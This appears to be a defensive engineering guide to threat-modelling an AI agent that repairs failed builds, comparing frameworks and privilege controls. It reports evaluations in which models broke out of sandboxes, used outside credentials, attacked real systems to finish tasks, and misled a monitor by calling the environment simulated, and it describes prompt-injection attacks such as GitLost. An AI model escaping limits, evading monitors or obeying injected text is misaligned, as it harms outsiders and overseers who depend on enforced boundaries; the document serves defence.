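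Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It already recognised the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. With no changes to the situation, it kept engaging with the company's system in about 69 per cent of samples. Proof that the business had existed for years barely changed that rate. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced it to about 23 per cent, almost all of it read-only, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. A clear statement of scope takes little effort and can evidently work well, but Mythos 5's results are a reason not to rely on it alone.

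### How often models cross a boundary

Anthropic has since run several tests of this behaviour. For its September assessment, it built simulated capture-the-flag exercises that an agent could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. It also built software engineering, data engineering and system administration tasks that an agent could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

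*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something useful outside. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), adds that the test uses 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. Some prompts suggest urgency, but none includes an instruction to leave the sandbox or permission to use outside resources. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers results from weakened sandboxes that Anthropic published two weeks earlier.

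| Test | What counted | Mythos 5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag simulation, September | At least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system | 82% | Opus 5: 31%; Mythos 5.1: 33% |
| Non-cyber coding tasks, September | A concrete attempt to get out of the sandbox | 59% | Opus 5: 15%; Mythos 5.1: 0% |
| Weakened sandbox, early November | Use of credentials or files from outside | 39% | Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |
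| Siren, late November | Use of outside resources without reasonable authorisation | 25.8% | Mythos 5.1: 12.7%; Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2: 0.6–1.6% |

Mythos 5 did much worse than its successors in every test, but the figures don't show steady improvement from one model to the next. In the capture-the-flag simulation, which Anthropic ran 150 times, the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 21 and 22 per cent of runs, less often than Opus 5. Mythos 5 looks more like an unusually bad model than the last point on a long downward trend.

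The percentages also depend heavily on the test. In the September exercises, an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in the September coding tasks, but that result alone would have been misleading, because the model misused outside resources in about one in eight Siren scenarios. Anthropic also reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox weakness to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated this as low in severity.

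Results also depend on what a test counts. According to 杨, the newest models misused outside resources in fewer than 2 per cent of Siren scenarios, but reached or tried to reach outside in 21 to 32 per cent. The larger figure is more useful to a sandbox designer because it indicates how often an agent will find a gap if there is one. Such attempts fell by 68 to 96 per cent when the prompt described the sandbox and its rules and told the model to stop and report when it lacked access.

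Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that this recognition appeared to shape a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives little indication of how that changed the model's behaviour, and nobody has established the size or direction of the overall effect. A model might behave better when it suspects a test, which would make the recent results look too good. But suspicion may have made the results worse in the September capture-the-flag exercises, where models took severely harmful actions only when they described something about the situation as fake.

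### A faulty setup or a misaligned model?

There is a strong case for blaming the way the tests were set up. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. Anthropic's instructions also did not define the scope of the exercises, and one model ignored evidence that its target was real but obeyed a plain note from the operator. OpenAI gave many agents access to a shared service that could reach the internet, and its staff let the evaluation continue after an alert. Engineers can fix all of these problems without changing a model.

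However, models behaved differently in the same setup. When researchers replayed the point at which Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back only about 23 per cent of the time, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always held back. This comparison covers a single step, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were continuing a history that Mythos 5 had written. But Opus 5 almost never held back at the equivalent point in the internal research model's transcript, so good behaviour in one situation is weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

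In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

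Training seems to matter too. When Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, none of eight production models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat for higher scores did so in 38 per cent of runs. Anthropic also left some training on respecting boundaries out of the final Mythos 5, partly because of concerns that it made the model lazy and because staff found the version without it more usable. It now considers that a mistake. Customers would not normally know about such a choice when they upgrade, so a change of model is a good reason to revisit the threat model.

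The evidence best supports a combination of the two explanations. A gap in the setup made each incident possible, and the model's behaviour determined what happened as a result. Anthropic's account is somewhat more credible because the company changed its mind towards the less flattering diagnosis, though METR's independent investigation will be a better check. A threat model should therefore assume that some limit will fail, and should treat a model's good record as a reason to expect fewer incidents but never as a boundary in itself.

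### Cyber tests and everyday coding

One objection is that these incidents reveal little about coding agents in ordinary use, because the models had been told to attack something and the testers had switched off safeguards that customers normally have. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to conduct a cyberattack. It also found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely.

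But those filters look for cyberattacks, and an agent repairing a build may cross a boundary without doing anything that resembles one. Claude Code's automatic check on an agent's actions fits everyday coding more closely. It would have stopped two of the three incidents, but it blocked only 7 per cent of the internal research model's actions.

A separate monitor that reviews activity afterwards flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. When researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. A team that relies on a similar monitor should check whether it can judge an agent's actions without the agent's explanation.

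The behaviour also occurs outside cyber tests. Siren and the September coding tasks involved routine work, and the accident with Mythos Preview happened when a researcher asked for a simple administrative job. One of OpenAI's early warning signs was an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet during training. The task depended on linked files that the agent could not reach, so it tried to compromise the package service. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. Ordinary software projects contain many broken links and missing permissions, so the example agent would probably meet similar obstacles.

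There is less evidence about how often this leads to harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models had exploited sandbox misconfigurations during internal tests, but had not compromised an outside system in any of these cases. An Anthropic report covering Mythos 5.1 found that fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored responses contained unwanted actions aimed at completing the user's task.

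That rate is low per response, but the risk accumulates over a long task. If a task took 300 responses and the true rate were close to 0.01 per cent, about three tasks in a hundred would include an unwanted action, assuming such actions were spread evenly. Many of those actions might be trivial. A team that runs thousands of unattended tasks a week should still expect some unwanted actions and decide beforehand which would be serious enough to stop the agent.

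## How is the threat model built, step by step?

A useful threat model is mostly plain lists and tables. Suppose the example agent that repairs failed builds works for a company with one public repository and several private ones.

GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) describes a real agent much like it, CI Doctor, which investigates failed builds, and reports that 9 of the 13 pull requests CI Doctor proposed were merged. In June, GitHub (2026) released Agentic Workflows, the system behind CI Doctor, as a public preview.

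Published threat models for such systems are a good source of ideas. One of the most complete comes from Apache Magpie (2026), a set of agent tools for open-source maintainers. Unlike the example agent, Magpie requires a person to confirm each change it makes to a project's systems, but much of its threat model still applies.

### What to protect and how data moves

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to start with assets instead of attacks, and to ask early which actions the system should never take. For the example agent, those might be deploying to production and changing its own permissions. The company's assets include:

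- source code, including the private repositories
- credentials, namely the agent's repository token, the key for calling the model, and a production token that can deploy the company's service
- the service itself
- the build machines and the package caches they share
- records of past agent sessions
- the reviewers' time, and their trust in the agent's work
- other people's computers, which an agent may reach while looking for a way to finish its task

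The production token is on the list because the same pipeline tests and deploys the code. The token is in the pipeline's environment, so it is part of the agent's ambient authority.

Next, the team traces a single run from start to finish and marks each trust boundary.

| What happens | What moves | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| The harness collects the build log, related issues and the instruction file | Text, some of it from strangers | Text into the prompt |
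| The model proposes a command and the harness runs it | Commands | Model to build machine |
| The agent installs packages | Code that strangers wrote | Registry to build machine |
| Commands contact other systems | Requests and the data in them | Build machine to network |
| The agent opens a pull request, and the pipeline tests it | Code and configuration | Agent's branch to pipeline |
| A person reads the pull request and merges it | A description and a set of changes | Agent to reviewer |
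| The harness saves a record of the session | Everything the agent read | Build machine to log store |

The company can't simply close the first boundary. *GitInject* (2026) points out that pipeline agents have to read issues from anonymous users, pull request descriptions from outside contributors and comments in third-party code. The agents need these sources because they contain the information about the fault.

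Opening a pull request starts the pipeline, which is a separate program, but diagrams of the agent tend to end at the pull request. This makes the boundary between the agent's branch and the pipeline easy to overlook. Goel describes pipelines as privilege amplifiers because a workflow that the agent triggers may hold production credentials that the agent's sandbox lacks.

Some boundaries are moments in time. Magpie handles reports of security flaws, which are secret until the project publishes an advisory, so its threat model treats publication as a boundary. The threat model also describes an attack in which one session stores a hostile report and another reads the stored copy seven days later. Text from a stranger remains untrusted even after the company's own agent has saved it.

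A trust boundary belongs on the diagram only if something enforces it. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), everything in a GitHub Actions pipeline runs in one trust domain by default, so an agent there can read the secrets and interfere with the tool servers. A diagram that shows the agent and the credentials in separate boxes is wrong unless the team has isolated them from each other.

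### Who or what could cause the harm

The team then considers four sources of harm at each boundary: an outsider, an authorised user, an honest mistake by the agent, and an action the agent takes without being instructed to. With seven boundaries, that makes 28 questions. Many of the answers are uninteresting, but going through them takes an afternoon at most and stops the team from thinking only about hackers.

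The team needs to ask about the agent's mistakes separately from attacks, as a test by Deng and colleagues shows. A user asked OpenClaw for a basic security check. Through a series of individually reasonable steps, the agent changed the firewall, restarted services improperly and left the system inaccessible. A team that asked only what an attacker might want would probably have missed this.

Magpie's list of adversaries includes a "negligent insider", who has full access and no bad intentions, and a "steered agent", which tries to follow any instructions in the text it has read. The program that checks the agent's commands treats "an injected instruction and an honest mistake" identically. This is sensible because a blocked command does no harm, regardless of its cause. The threat model should still list the causes separately because they need different fixes afterwards.

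### Five aids to finding threats

Several published aids help a team answer "What can go wrong?" The easiest way to compare them is to try each on the same boundary, here the one where text enters the prompt.

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in the 1990s. Its name stands for six kinds of threat, and each suggests something at this boundary:

- **Spoofing:** A stranger's issue claims to come from a maintainer.
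- **Tampering:** Text in a log changes the repair that the agent makes.
- **Repudiation:** The records show only the agent's account, so nobody can tell whose text led to a change.
- **Information disclosure:** The agent quotes private code in a public pull request.
- **Denial of service:** A flood of issues uses up the month's budget for the model.
- **Elevation of privilege:** A stranger who can't write to the repository gets the agent to do it.

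STRIDE is weaker on how an attack happens. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), which describes a system for tracking threats to agents' tool servers, argues that STRIDE deals with concrete system actions and does not naturally capture attacks on a model's reasoning. But all 38 tool-server threats on the list it relies on fit into a STRIDE category. The categories seem to work well for sorting threats a team already knows about, and less well for suggesting unfamiliar ones.

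An agent also fits badly into the diagrams used with STRIDE. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026) notes that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. A team that draws it only as a process may overlook what it could do as an actor.

An attack tree starts from a bad outcome and works backwards. For example, private code becomes public if the agent has all three parts of the lethal trifecta (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out) and the model follows hostile text in that content. The team can prevent the leak by removing whichever of these four conditions is easiest to remove.

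GitLost, a July 2026 proof of concept by Noma Security, followed this pattern. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* explains that a public issue steered a GitHub workflow that could read private repositories and post public comments. STRIDE would have listed the disclosure, but the tree also shows that a token with narrower permissions would have prevented it.

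Attack trees take longer to draw than lists, and a team won't draw one for an outcome it hasn't thought of. Starting the tree from an event, such as "the production database is gone", instead of an attacker's goal helps because the tree can then include mistakes. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) builds a longer method around attack trees and ties each step in a tree to a requirement that an auditor can check.

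OWASP, a community that publishes security guidance, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Giskard (2025) lists the ten entries: goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. About half apply directly where text enters the prompt. The entry on trust adds a threat that the STRIDE list lacked. Hostile text could make the agent describe a bad change so persuasively that the reviewer approves it.

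OWASP (2025) links entries in its list of agent risks to real cases, such as Amazon Q for tool misuse, which makes them easier to explain to colleagues. But the list is a poor fit for actions the agent was not told to take. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* says the rogue agents entry covers "compromised or malicious agents", which leaves out an agent that uses a colleague's password to finish a legitimate repair. The closest entry is tool misuse, which also covers ambiguous prompts and excessive access, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

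*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats. OWASP's agentic security work scored highest, at 65.3 per cent. The paper also reports that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any single category. Both findings can be true only if the percentage is an average score and not the share of threats covered. An AI model drafted the list of threats, which leaves out those that a single agent already faces, so the result is only limited evidence about the example agent.

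MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of specific techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Zenity, which helped write the entries on agents, describes one called "exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation", in which an attacker gets an agent to hide data in the details of a tool call that looks legitimate. The team can check every tool the example agent has for this technique and might find, for instance, that a request for a package could carry a few characters of a stolen key in the package's name.

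Mapping attacks to ATLAS can also show which techniques they have in common. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) did this for attacks on OpenClaw, since blocking a shared technique can stop several attacks.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises MITRE ATLAS for relying on documented attacks, covering agent systems thinly and not prescribing controls. Some of that criticism is out of date. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques, more than ten new mitigations and a move to monthly updates. But because ATLAS catalogues attackers' techniques, it still has no obvious place for harm that an agent causes without being attacked.

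*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) describes MAESTRO, which divides an agent system into seven layers: the model, the data, the software framework, the infrastructure, monitoring, security, and the wider ecosystem of agents and users. The team follows a hostile issue through these layers to find risks beyond the prompt. For example, it checks whether session records in the monitoring layer leak secrets and whether the issue's text could also fool an AI reviewer in the security layer.

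MAESTRO's drawback is its very long list of threats. Huang includes theft of the model and manipulation of agents' prices, which hardly matter to a company that rents a model to repair its builds. But MAESTRO is better at finding mistakes than its catalogue suggests. When Bishop Fox applied it to an agent that books flights, the exercise turned up bookings for the wrong employee and in the wrong year, with no attacker involved. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for peer review in June, has ten layers, so a team should note which version it used.

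For the example agent, STRIDE at every boundary and attack trees for the worst few outcomes would probably find most of the important threats. The OWASP list is a quick check for omissions, and ATLAS is most useful to whoever writes the tests. MAESTRO is worth its length when a company runs several agents or its own models. Teams that need to translate between frameworks can use OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which maps 51 risks to 25 frameworks, including ATLAS. None of the five reliably covers actions the agent takes without being instructed to, so the team has to ask separately what the agent could do to get unstuck at each point where it might get stuck.

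### Suppose the attacker controls the agent

Next, the team uses the assume-compromise test to quickly judge how bad each threat on its list could be. The team assumes that the model follows the attacker completely, crosses out every defence that depends on the model's judgement, and works out what the remaining enforced limits would prevent.

GitHub designed Agentic Workflows this way. Its engineers assume that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels and abuse the legitimate ones. So they keep secrets out of the agent's container, and a separate proxy holds the key for calling the model. The agent can only queue changes to the repository. After it exits, the changes go through fixed checks, and only those that pass are published. A workflow's author can, for example, allow at most three pull requests per run.

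The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. GitHub's *Security Architecture* includes in it the hardware, the kernel, the container software, the network firewall, the proxy and the gateway that starts tool servers. If one of these fails, the protections that depend on it may fail too.

One of GitHub's layers fails the test because it relies on a second AI agent to check for leaked secrets and malicious changes before anything is published. By default, that agent uses the same AI engine as the first, so text that misled one could mislead the other. The check may still catch a lot, but the team should cross it out here and treat it as extra protection.

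The results for the example agent, before and after some changes to its access, might look like this:

| The attacker tries to | Original setup | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy to production | Succeeds with the token in the environment | Fails, because the token is gone |
| Read the other private repositories | Succeeds, because the agent's token covers them all | Fails, because the token covers one repository |
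| Send data to any outside address | Succeeds | Fails, except through approved addresses |
| Merge a change | Fails, because only a person's account can merge | Fails |
| Hide a weakness in a repair | Succeeds if the reviewer misses it | Succeeds if the reviewer misses it |
| Run up the bill for the model | Succeeds | Succeeds up to a spending cap |

Whatever still succeeds is the agent's blast radius, meaning everything it could read, change or destroy if it acted as badly as its access allows. The right-hand column applies only if the limits on tokens and network access work, which takes some engineering. It also shows that those limits can't stop the agent from putting a subtle flaw in a repair that the company asked for.

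The test is worth running on the company's own configuration even if the vendor has already run it on the product. Aident observes that GitHub's layers do not make an overly broad credential harmless, and GitHub itself treats setting the right token permissions as the customer's responsibility.

### How often it might happen

A rough calculation with illustrative figures shows how much the changes help. Suppose the agent runs 5,000 times a month, one run in 500 encounters hostile text, and the model follows its instructions 2 per cent of the time.

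That makes 60,000 runs a year, and the agent reads hostile text in 120 of them. At a 2 per cent success rate, the expected number of successful attacks is 2.4 a year. The chance that all 120 attempts fail is 0.98 to the power of 120, or about 9 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 91 per cent.

Suppose a successful attack would cost the company $200,000 if the production token is within reach, because the attacker could take down the service. Without the token, it would cost $5,000, mostly in time spent cleaning up.

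| Change | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 91% | $480,000 |
| Halve the obedience rate to 1% | 1.2 | 70% | $240,000 |
| Remove the production token | 2.4 | 91% | $12,000 |

Even if a model's developers halved the obedience rate, the company would still have a 70 per cent chance of trouble each year. Getting that below 10 per cent would require a model that obeys hostile text about once in 1,100 attempts. Removing the token cuts the expected loss by 97.5 per cent, even though it doesn't stop any injections. It also protects against mistakes and uninstructed actions involving the token, which the figure of 2.4 doesn't include.

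The calculation treats the 120 attempts as independent, which they probably wouldn't be. An attacker who finds wording that works will use it again, so successes would tend to cluster. For the same average, clustering means more years without any incident and some much worse years.

### Are the probabilities worth anything?

These numbers are guesses and could be badly wrong. For Claude Code alone, attack success rates range from under one in a thousand in Anthropic's July test to 80 per cent for Rehberger's attack, which would mean anything from less than one success in eight years to 96 a year. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) reports a case where defences cut the success rate from 80 to 15 per cent, which would still mean 18 successes a year. The share of runs in which the agent reads hostile text is even harder to estimate, because a company can only count the attacks it notices.

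But the company can choose between the two changes without knowing the number of successes a year. Call that number N, and call the loss from each success H with the token and L without it. Halving the obedience rate saves N × H/2 a year, and removing the token saves N × (H − L). Removing the token saves more whenever L is less than half of H, whatever the value of N. The company only has to judge whether a bad pull request would cause less than half the loss of a bad deployment, and most engineers could judge that without a calculation.

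Ranking threats requires some precision, though less than prediction does. If one threat seems ten times as likely as another but a tenth as damaging, the team can't rank them with guesses this rough and might as well start with the one that is easier to fix.

Microsoft objects to multiplying severity by likelihood, because a severe threat with a tiny probability gets a low score, which people then use to dismiss it. It suggests setting priorities by impact and using likelihood to choose the response, so that frequent failures get automatic controls and rare, severe ones may rely on people who know when to step in. Part of its argument concerns products with vast numbers of users and applies less to a small company. At 60,000 runs a year, a one-in-a-million failure has only about a 6 per cent chance of happening in a year. But a low score can still falsely reassure a small company, particularly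 when nobody knows whether the probability is one in a million or one in a thousand.

### Defences and owners

The example agent's threats can therefore be ranked by impact first and likelihood second. "Severe" means a public leak, an outage or harm to outsiders, and "serious" means days of repair work. The ratings describe the original setup.

| Boundary | Source | Threat | Rating | Defence | Owner |
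|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text into the prompt | Outsider | An issue gets the agent to publish private code | Severe, likely | A token that covers one repository | Platform team |
| Registry to build machine | Outsider | An installation script steals credentials | Severe, possible | Approved package versions, and no lasting credentials on the machine | Platform team |
| Agent's branch to pipeline | Outsider | A changed configuration file runs with the pipeline's access before review | Severe, possible | No secrets for pipeline runs on the agent's branches | Release manager |
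| Model to build machine | Uninstructed action | The agent uses the production token to get past a failed check | Severe, rare | Removal of the token | Release manager |
| Build machine to network | Uninstructed action | The agent can't download a file and breaks into a service that has it | Severe, rare | A list of approved addresses, and a tested way to give up | Security lead |
| Agent to reviewer | Outsider | A sound repair contains a hidden weakness | Severe, rare | A second reviewer for sensitive files | Maintainers |
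| Text into the prompt | Authorised user | A developer insists that the build must pass, and the agent switches off tests | Serious, likely | A named reviewer for changes to tests | Maintainers |
| Model to build machine | Mistake | The agent clears a cache that other builds need | Serious, likely | A separate machine for each run | Platform team |
| Build machine to log store | Mistake | A session record keeps a password | Serious, likely | Removal of secrets before saving | Security lead |

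Another defence at the first boundary is to show the agent less. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that screens issues and comments by who wrote them and whether anyone has vetted them, rather than by their wording, which attackers can keep changing. This would sometimes hide useful information from the example agent, since a stranger's bug report can be the best clue to why a build failed.

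Each row needs an owner because defences weaken over time. The owner notices when the approved list has grown to 400 addresses, and has the authority to stop the agent after an alert like the one OpenAI's staff received in June.

### What would make the model wrong

The last step is to write down what the threat model takes for granted and what would void each assumption.

| Assumption | What would void it |
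|---|---|
| A person reads each change before merging it | The company turns on automatic merging, or reviewers start approving without reading |
| The agent's environment holds no production token | A new step in the pipeline brings one back |
| Each run starts on a clean machine | An engineer adds a shared cache to save time |
| The package service only delivers packages | Someone finds a flaw in it, as OpenAI's agents did |
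| The model behaves as it did in the last round of tests | The vendor releases a new version |

Magpie is unusually explicit about the first of these. It assumes a competent reviewer acting in good faith, and warns that a reviewer who approves the agent's work without examining it turns a supervised system into an autonomous one, which its threat model doesn't cover. No automatic check would detect this, because no setting would have changed.

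Magpie also labels its claims by origin, so readers can tell what a maintainer has confirmed from what someone inferred from the code. An unconfirmed claim can't justify closing a bug report. The project lists 36 properties that it promises and 17 that it does not, including some that users might easily assume. For example, its command checker is not a sandbox and lets commands through if the checker itself fails.

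Before publishing, the maintainers checked how the draft would have classified about 40 past problems. Three of its claims would have led them to dismiss problems they had fixed, so they narrowed those claims. A team with a new agent has no such history, but it could test its draft against other people's incidents. The Nx and Cursor compromises, for instance, would show whether the threat model covers stolen publishing tokens and old session records.

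Magpie's maintainers revise the threat model when a new kind of tool ships, when the sandbox settings change, or when someone reports a problem that they can't classify under it. A proposed change to the settings must include matching changes to the threat model. The company could adopt the same rule for the example agent, so that anyone who widens its token's access or adds an address to its approved list must also edit the threat model row that depends on that setting.

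## What should the agent be allowed to touch?

A privilege boundary is a limit on an agent that another component enforces, whatever text the model produces. It can apply to identity (which account the agent acts under), data (what it can read) or effects (what it can change). The freeze on changes at Replit was only an instruction, so it was not a privilege boundary. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* includes the axiom that "authorization without enforcement is advisory". Another of its axioms is that a permission must be checked when the agent acts, since the conditions that justified it may no longer hold.

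### What a developer's account brings with it

The quickest way to try out an agent is to run it on a developer's machine under the developer's own account, which gives it all of the developer's ambient authority. NIST's 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* lists this setup among several shortcuts that bring back security problems from decades ago.

Suppose the example agent began as a prototype on a senior developer's laptop. It could read every private repository, use a cloud login the developer had left open, and publish packages with a saved token. The company's rule that only a person's account may merge changes would not have stopped the agent from merging, because it was using the developer's account.

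Many of these credentials are static keys, which work for anyone who has a copy. According to NIST, such keys give broad access to a service, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that repairs builds routinely reads those files, so even if its own access is strictly limited, it may find a forgotten key and use it. The company therefore also has to remove stray keys from the places the agent reads.

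An agent that uses a company-wide service account can also give people access they don't have themselves. In one of Goel's scenarios, an agent that can read proprietary source code helps developers across a company, including some who have no access to that code. This is Hardy's confused deputy again. One remedy is an "on-behalf-of" token, which limits the agent to what the person asking may do. This requires extra infrastructure and can interrupt work if the limits are too narrow.

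No person asks the example agent to start, so it needs permissions of its own.

| Area | Prototype under the developer's account | Agent with its own permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Reads and changes every repository, and can merge its own work | Reads one repository, writes to its own branches and opens pull requests |
| Build system | Edits and starts any pipeline, including deployment | Starts only the test pipeline and cannot edit its configuration |
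| Package registry | Installs any package and publishes new versions of the company's own | Downloads approved versions and cannot publish |
| Cloud | Controls production servers and databases through the open login | Has no access |
| Secrets | Reads keys in files, environment variables and logs | Holds one token that expires after the run, while a broker keeps the other keys |

Most build repairs need only the access listed in the right-hand column. The main exception is a fault in the pipeline configuration, which the agent would have to report to a person.

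### A separate identity and short-lived tokens

The company could set up the new permissions in this way:

1. It registers the agent under its own identity and names a team responsible for it.
2. It sets a ceiling, the most access that any run may ever receive.
3. When a build fails, the program that starts the agent asks a credential broker for access and specifies what this run needs.
4. The broker compares the request with the ceiling and refuses anything above it.
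5. The broker issues a token for this run only and ties it to this copy of the agent.
6. The repository service checks the token on every request until it expires, shortly after the run should have finished.

The middle steps follow a model that the Cloud Security Alliance recommends for agents that decide what to do as they run. NIST points to existing standards that companies can use, such as OAuth 2.0, which many websites use to give one service limited access to another, and SPIFFE, which gives programs identities that other programs can verify.

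Short-lived credentials would have helped in the Cursor case, where old session records still contained working credentials. They help less during a run, because a malicious installation script can use a token within seconds. Some tokens work only if the caller also proves that it holds a matching cryptographic key, so a thief who copies such a token to another computer can't use it without the key.

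### Secrets outside the agent's reach

A broker can also keep a secret away from the agent, as GitHub's proxy does with the key for calling the model. The agent sends a request without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request.

Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, extend the idea to private data. Their example is an agent that sends an invoice to someone for approval:

1. A gateway stores the invoice and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary, such as the vendor, the amount and the due date.
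2. The agent plans with the summary and proposes sending the invoice to a particular address.
3. The gateway assembles the full request, including the recipient and the version of the invoice, and a policy engine approves or refuses exactly that request.
4. A separate executor, the only component that can send email, checks that the approval matches the request and that nobody has used it before. It then fetches the invoice and sends it.

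The gateway uses a secret key to calculate an authentication code from every field of the request, and includes that code in the approval. If the agent changes the recipient afterwards, the authentication code no longer matches and the executor refuses the request. This method suits passwords better than source code, because a coding agent has to read source code to repair it.

A broker, a component outside the sandbox that sends approved requests on the agent's behalf, needs to check what a request contains as well as where it is going. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested an agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. With the network closed, no attack did any harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 legitimate runs in one set of tasks and 12 of 24 in another. With a broker, the reports arrived, but so did secrets that injected text had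 told the agent to include.

Singh and Srinivasa then blocked any upload that contained a complete line from a file of secrets. Two attacks got past this check by sending the secret value without the label in front of it. A stricter rule that accepted only an exact report stopped both attacks in a separate test, but it also rejected reports with harmless formatting differences until the researchers adjusted it. These were small tests with one model, but they show that a list of approved destinations can let data out by design.

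### Rights that shrink with delegation

An agent may hand part of its task to a sub-agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that each handover reduce authority. When the example agent wants a sub-agent to run tests, the broker would compare the requested rights with those in the agent's own token. It would issue only the rights that appear in both, with an expiry time no later than that token's, and record who delegated to whom.

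This doesn't help if the receiving agent already has greater rights. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem in a simulated home. A malicious search agent with no access to the door lock asked the smart-lock agent to open the front door, and the smart-lock agent did. This required no change to the search agent's permissions. To prevent this, the system has to judge a request by the rights of whoever started it, or at least keep track of where it came from.

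### How a pipeline enlarges a small permission

Letting an agent write to a branch can be risky even though nothing on the branch reaches customers until someone merges it. Many pipelines run new code as soon as it arrives, and that code may be able to use any deployment credential on the pipeline's machine.

The agent can also obtain credentials from what it reads. Goel notes that pipeline logs may contain tokens, and the example agent reads logs to do its job. An agent that can start one workflow after another may also bypass an approval step meant to cover every deployment.

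To find everything an agent can affect, a team can list what the agent can write to, then list the programs that will later run or follow what it writes. The team adds those programs' permissions to the agent's and repeats the process with whatever those programs can write to, until the list stops growing. The example agent's own token gives access to just one repository, but the chain might lead from a test file to the test pipeline, then to a cache that all builds share, and then to the release pipeline, which can publish packages.

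The company can break this chain by separating the right to propose a change from the right to deploy it:

1. The agent writes to its own branch and opens a pull request.
2. The test pipeline runs the branch on a separate machine with no secrets and no shared cache. It takes its configuration from the main branch, which the agent can't change.
3. A person reviews the pull request and approves one exact version. Any later change cancels the approval.
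4. After the merge, a release pipeline with its own identity builds and deploys that version.

The approval is tied to one version because the agent could otherwise add to the pull request after the reviewer has read it. The deployment credential exists only in the release pipeline, which runs nothing from the agent without a person's approval.

### Checking each action against the task and the data

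These permissions stay the same throughout a run, even if the agent reads something hostile halfway through. Several research systems make finer decisions by checking each tool call against what the task requires or what the agent has read. SEAgent, by Ji and colleagues, tracks the flow of information between tools and agents. *Progent*, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), checks calls against rules that a language model writes for each task. CaMeL separates planning from the handling of untrusted text.

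Most of the tests use AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. It measures how many ordinary tasks an agent completes and how many injected attacks succeed. The task figures below for Progent and CaMeL come from Singh and Srinivasa.

| Design | Test set | Successful attacks | Ordinary work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | AgentDojo for attacks, API-Bank for ordinary work | From 39.1% to 0% | Correct tool calls from 73.0% to 68.3% |
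| Progent | AgentDojo | From 39.9% to 1.0% | From 79.4% to 76.3% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | "Provable security" on the tasks it solves | From 84% to 77% |
| SecureClaw | AgentDojo | From 31.5% to 0.6% | From 70.1% to 60.8% |

The rows come from different experiments with different models, so they can't be used to rank the designs. AgentDojo contains no software projects, so it is an uncertain guide to how much the designs would hinder a coding agent.

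SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which central rules override what an individual program or agent would allow. Its operators label each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is trustworthy or private. As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of where information flowed, and it searches this graph for forbidden paths before each tool call. One rule blocks a write of moderate or high sensitivity if unfiltered information from outside appears earlier on the path. Another rule would have stopped the search agent from unlocking the door.

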